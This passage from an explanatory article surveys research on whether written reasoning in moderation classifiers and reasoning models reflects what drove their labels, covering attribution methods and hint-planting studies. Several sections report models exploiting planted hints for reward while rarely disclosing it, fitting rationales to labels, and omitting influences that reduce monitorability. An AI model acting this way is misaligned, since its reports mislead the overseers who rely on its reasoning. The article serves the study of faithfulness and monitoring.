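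The reward for good reasoning favors plausible reasoning, because the judge has access to the policy and the text but not to what determines the network's output. Liu and colleagues write that their models increasingly produced rationales to fit the label. They measured whether the reasoning followed instructions, which they call "faithfulness", and whether it kept to the facts in the policy. Neither measure can show what determined the label.

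*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a second system, which labels user requests "harmless" or "harmful" and explains each label. The model first goes through supervised training, but too much of it made the model flag harmless requests. It is then trained with GRPO, using a reward of 1 or 0 from a language model that compares the output with a reference answer. If the reward were instead based on keywords shared with the reference answer, the model could score highly by labelling a request "harmful" while explaining that it is harmless. A reader can spot that contradiction, but can't tell when an explanation that fits the label played no part in producing it. An explanation written after the label never plays a part in producing it, because a language model can't use text it has not yet written.

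*GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) trains a model to write out its reasoning before it labels prompts and responses for harm. The reward depends on the format and on whether the labels are correct. When a label is wrong, the reward also encourages longer reasoning, up to a limit.

### One message, two explanations

Suppose a model enforces a policy that bans threats of violence. An account with 12 followers posts "Spoil the ending and I'll kill you," and the model writes that the message threatens to kill someone and labels it harmful. When an account with 12,000 followers posts the same message, the model writes that the sender is joking about a film and allows it.

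The reasoning interprets the message, which a list of word scores cannot do. "Kill" would probably get a high score, but it would also get one in a model that flags every message containing that word. However, the reasoning leaves out the follower count, which decided the label. Attributions can include the count because it is in the prompt, but its score depends on what happens to the reasoning when the software changes the count. The table shows the probability of "harmful" for each combination of count and reasoning.

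| Follower count in the prompt | Reasoning that finds a joke | Reasoning that finds a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.97 |

If the software changes the follower count from 12 to 12,000 and lets the model write new reasoning, the probability falls from 0.97 to 0.05. If it keeps the old reasoning, the probability falls only to 0.90, because the label still follows text that describes the message as a threat. An analyst who used the second method would conclude that the follower count hardly matters.

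Real moderation models behave somewhat like this. Liu and colleagues found that once the reasoning is written, the probability of the label is usually close to 0 or 1, since the reasoning often already contains the conclusion. To get more useful probabilities, they averaged over several samples of reasoning $r$ for the same prompt $q$:

$$P(y \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(r \mid q)}\bigl[P(y \mid r, q)\bigr]$$

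With four samples, the share of violations caught at 90% precision rose by 0.05 on one task, and more samples brought no further gain.

This average could also serve as the characteristic function for Shapley values. For each group of words, the software would show the model only those words, have it generate new reasoning several times, and average the probability of the label. That would capture the full effect of the follower count but take a lot of computation. For 40 words, KernelSHAP uses 2,128 groups by default, so four samples each would mean generating 8,512 responses to explain one label. Most methods keep the reasoning fixed because that requires no new generation.

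### Attribution through the reasoning

The simplest approach treats the whole response as the output to explain. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) attributes the log-probability of a generated text, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the text written before token $t$. An analyst usually wants to explain the classifier's label, but the label is only one of perhaps hundreds of tokens that this score covers. A word in the prompt such as "kill" could therefore score highly just because the reasoning quotes it.

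Other methods score each step separately. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which divides the prompt, reasoning and answer into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time, runs the model on the remaining text without generating anything new, and records how the log-probability of every later unit changes. It then fits a linear model to these changes. The number of runs is proportional to the number of units, so a prompt of 5 units and an output of 10 need about 15 runs.

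In the example, AttriCoT would probably give the follower count a low score for the label, because the old reasoning stays in place. But it would also score the count's effect on the sentence that calls the message a threat, and that sentence's effect on the label. An analyst who looked at both scores could see that the count affects the label indirectly, through that sentence.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows such routes automatically in models that read images and text. It scores each token's direct contribution to each later token, then traces these contributions forward through the reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also starts from scores between tokens, but averages them for each pair of sentences to make them easier to read. Tracing routes with AttriCoT's scores would need care, because each score links the presence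 of one unit to the log-probability of another, so multiplying scores along a route doesn't give the total effect.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic problems, using four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. They scored it by the area under a perturbation curve, a measure related to the deletion score. On grade-school mathematics, AttriCoT scored up to 15–30% higher, depending on the model, than the sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), and up to 70–165% higher than asking a language model for the attributions. *Thought Anchors* had found that sentences that plan or backtrack tend to have the most influence on later reasoning.

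None of these studies tested attribution on an RL-trained text classifier, and this result is the closest available. It is only indirect evidence, because all four models were distilled, meaning they learned by imitating another model's output. The measure also somewhat favours AttriCoT, because both work by perturbing units of the text. A better test would plant a rule about follower counts during training, as with the marker in a table of network connections, and check whether an attribution method finds it.

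### Planting a hint and reading the reasoning

Researchers have tested written reasoning more thoroughly. In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that it did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

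Chen and colleagues also studied further RL training that rewarded only the outcome. According to Young, this made the models mention hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. This is especially relevant to RL classifiers. If harmful posts in the training data mostly come from small accounts, a classifier can earn more reward by relying on the follower count, and it earns nothing extra for mentioning this.

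Young repeated the basic experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He asked 498 questions with and without each hint and found 10,276 cases in which a text hint changed the model's answer to the wrong option that the hint suggested. He then used two procedures to decide whether the reasoning disclosed the hint. In the first, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second counted the hint as disclosed if the reasoning matched any phrase on a list of key phrases, and sent only the remaining cases to three judge models.

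| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The row for the professor's opinion shows how much the result depends on whether the criterion counts every mention or only stated reasons. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of these cases it did not present the opinion as a reason for the answer. Moderators have the same problem if the reasoning mentions the follower count in passing but bases the verdict on something else.

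In Young's table, Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under one procedure and seventh under the other, which contradicts his claim that the ranking of models is stable across the two. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), he argues that a single faithfulness rate is not an objective property of a model. His rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, compared with the earlier 39%, and he suggests that the gap is due to more explicit hints, a different judge and possible updates to the model.

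A moderator who sees only the short justification beside the label may miss a disclosure that the full reasoning contains. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Where a hint appears also affects whether a model acknowledges using it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open-weight models for advice on subjects such as refugee resettlement. The user's leanings appeared in either the user's message or data returned by a tool, and were either summarized plainly or implied by raw material such as emails. When an answer matched those leanings, all 15 models were less likely to state an intention to tailor it if the information came from a tool or was only implied. The gap between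 user messages and tool data ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

This is discouraging for moderation, because account details in a moderation prompt are more like tool data than like a user's stated opinion. However, some of the answers that matched the information without the model mentioning it may have matched by coincidence. Each scenario appeared with both possible leanings, so a model that ignored the information could still match it up to half the time, and the observed rates were between 43% and 58%. If tool data influenced answers less than user messages did, the models would also have had less influence to disclose.

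### What silence about a hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They tested three small models not specially trained to reason. When the models switched to the hinted answer, their reasoning did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning.

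In the moderation example, the starting point is 12,000 followers and the reasoning that finds a joke. Changing only the count to 12 raises the probability of "harmful" by 0.05, the direct effect. Changing only the reasoning to the version written for 12 followers raises it by 0.85, the indirect effect. Most of the follower count's effect therefore comes through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions followers.

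Zaman and Srivastava gave models a hint about a professor's opinion and found that it had an indirect effect on the answer, through the reasoning, in every model and task. The reasoning was therefore more than a justification added after the answer was determined. This is only partly reassuring for a moderator, because reasoning can help cause a label and still leave out what caused the reasoning.

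They also sampled 128 responses per question and used those that switched to the hinted answer to estimate the chance that at least one of up to 16 reasoning texts would mention the hint. For the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% in one model but stayed below 50% in the other two. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take a rising rate as a sign of incompleteness, but the rate would also rise if mentions were just rare. A 5% chance per text gives a 56% chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts, and the moderator usually sees only one text. The 2026 version of their paper adds reasoning models and concludes more cautiously that missing hint words alone do not prove unfaithfulness.

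### Predicting other labels from the reasoning

Researchers can also check whether written reasoning helps to predict a model's answers on similar inputs. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on seven decision tasks. In six of them, a model predicts an outcome such as diabetes or income from a description of a person. Three other language models then predicted its answer for a similar person, first without its reasoning about the original person and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning achieved:

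$$\frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is one third. The three models tested scored between 29.8% and 38.4%, so their reasoning contained useful information. But when the model's answer differed between the two people, which is when an analyst would most need the reasoning, seeing it made the predictions 2 to 3 percentage points *less* accurate. According to the reasoning in one case, glucose was the main factor and the patient's genetic risk was unimportant, but raising only the genetic risk changed the answer from "no" to "yes".

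Lewis-Lim and colleagues also gave the models further RL training that favoured shorter reasoning, which many companies want because it costs less. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Most of the drop occurred because the models answered less consistently when asked the same question repeatedly, which no explanation could make up for. On the diabetes task, one model's consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5% and its score from 76.7% to 11.8%, while its reasoning still named glucose as the main factor.

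Shorter reasoning interfered less with detecting planted hints. When a prompt revealed the user's views, a monitoring model could still detect their influence about as well as before. When a medical question included a misleading remark about what most colleagues believe, detection became clearly worse only under the strongest pressure to be brief. In some of those cases the reasoning left out the remark, and in others it presented the conclusion as the model's own and cited the colleagues as agreeing with it.

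Among the studies of written reasoning, this experiment comes closest to testing RL classifiers, because the models had RL training and the tasks were mostly classification. However, the additional training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, not correct labels. None of these studies planted a cue in a moderation model's training data and checked whether the model's reasoning disclosed the cue.
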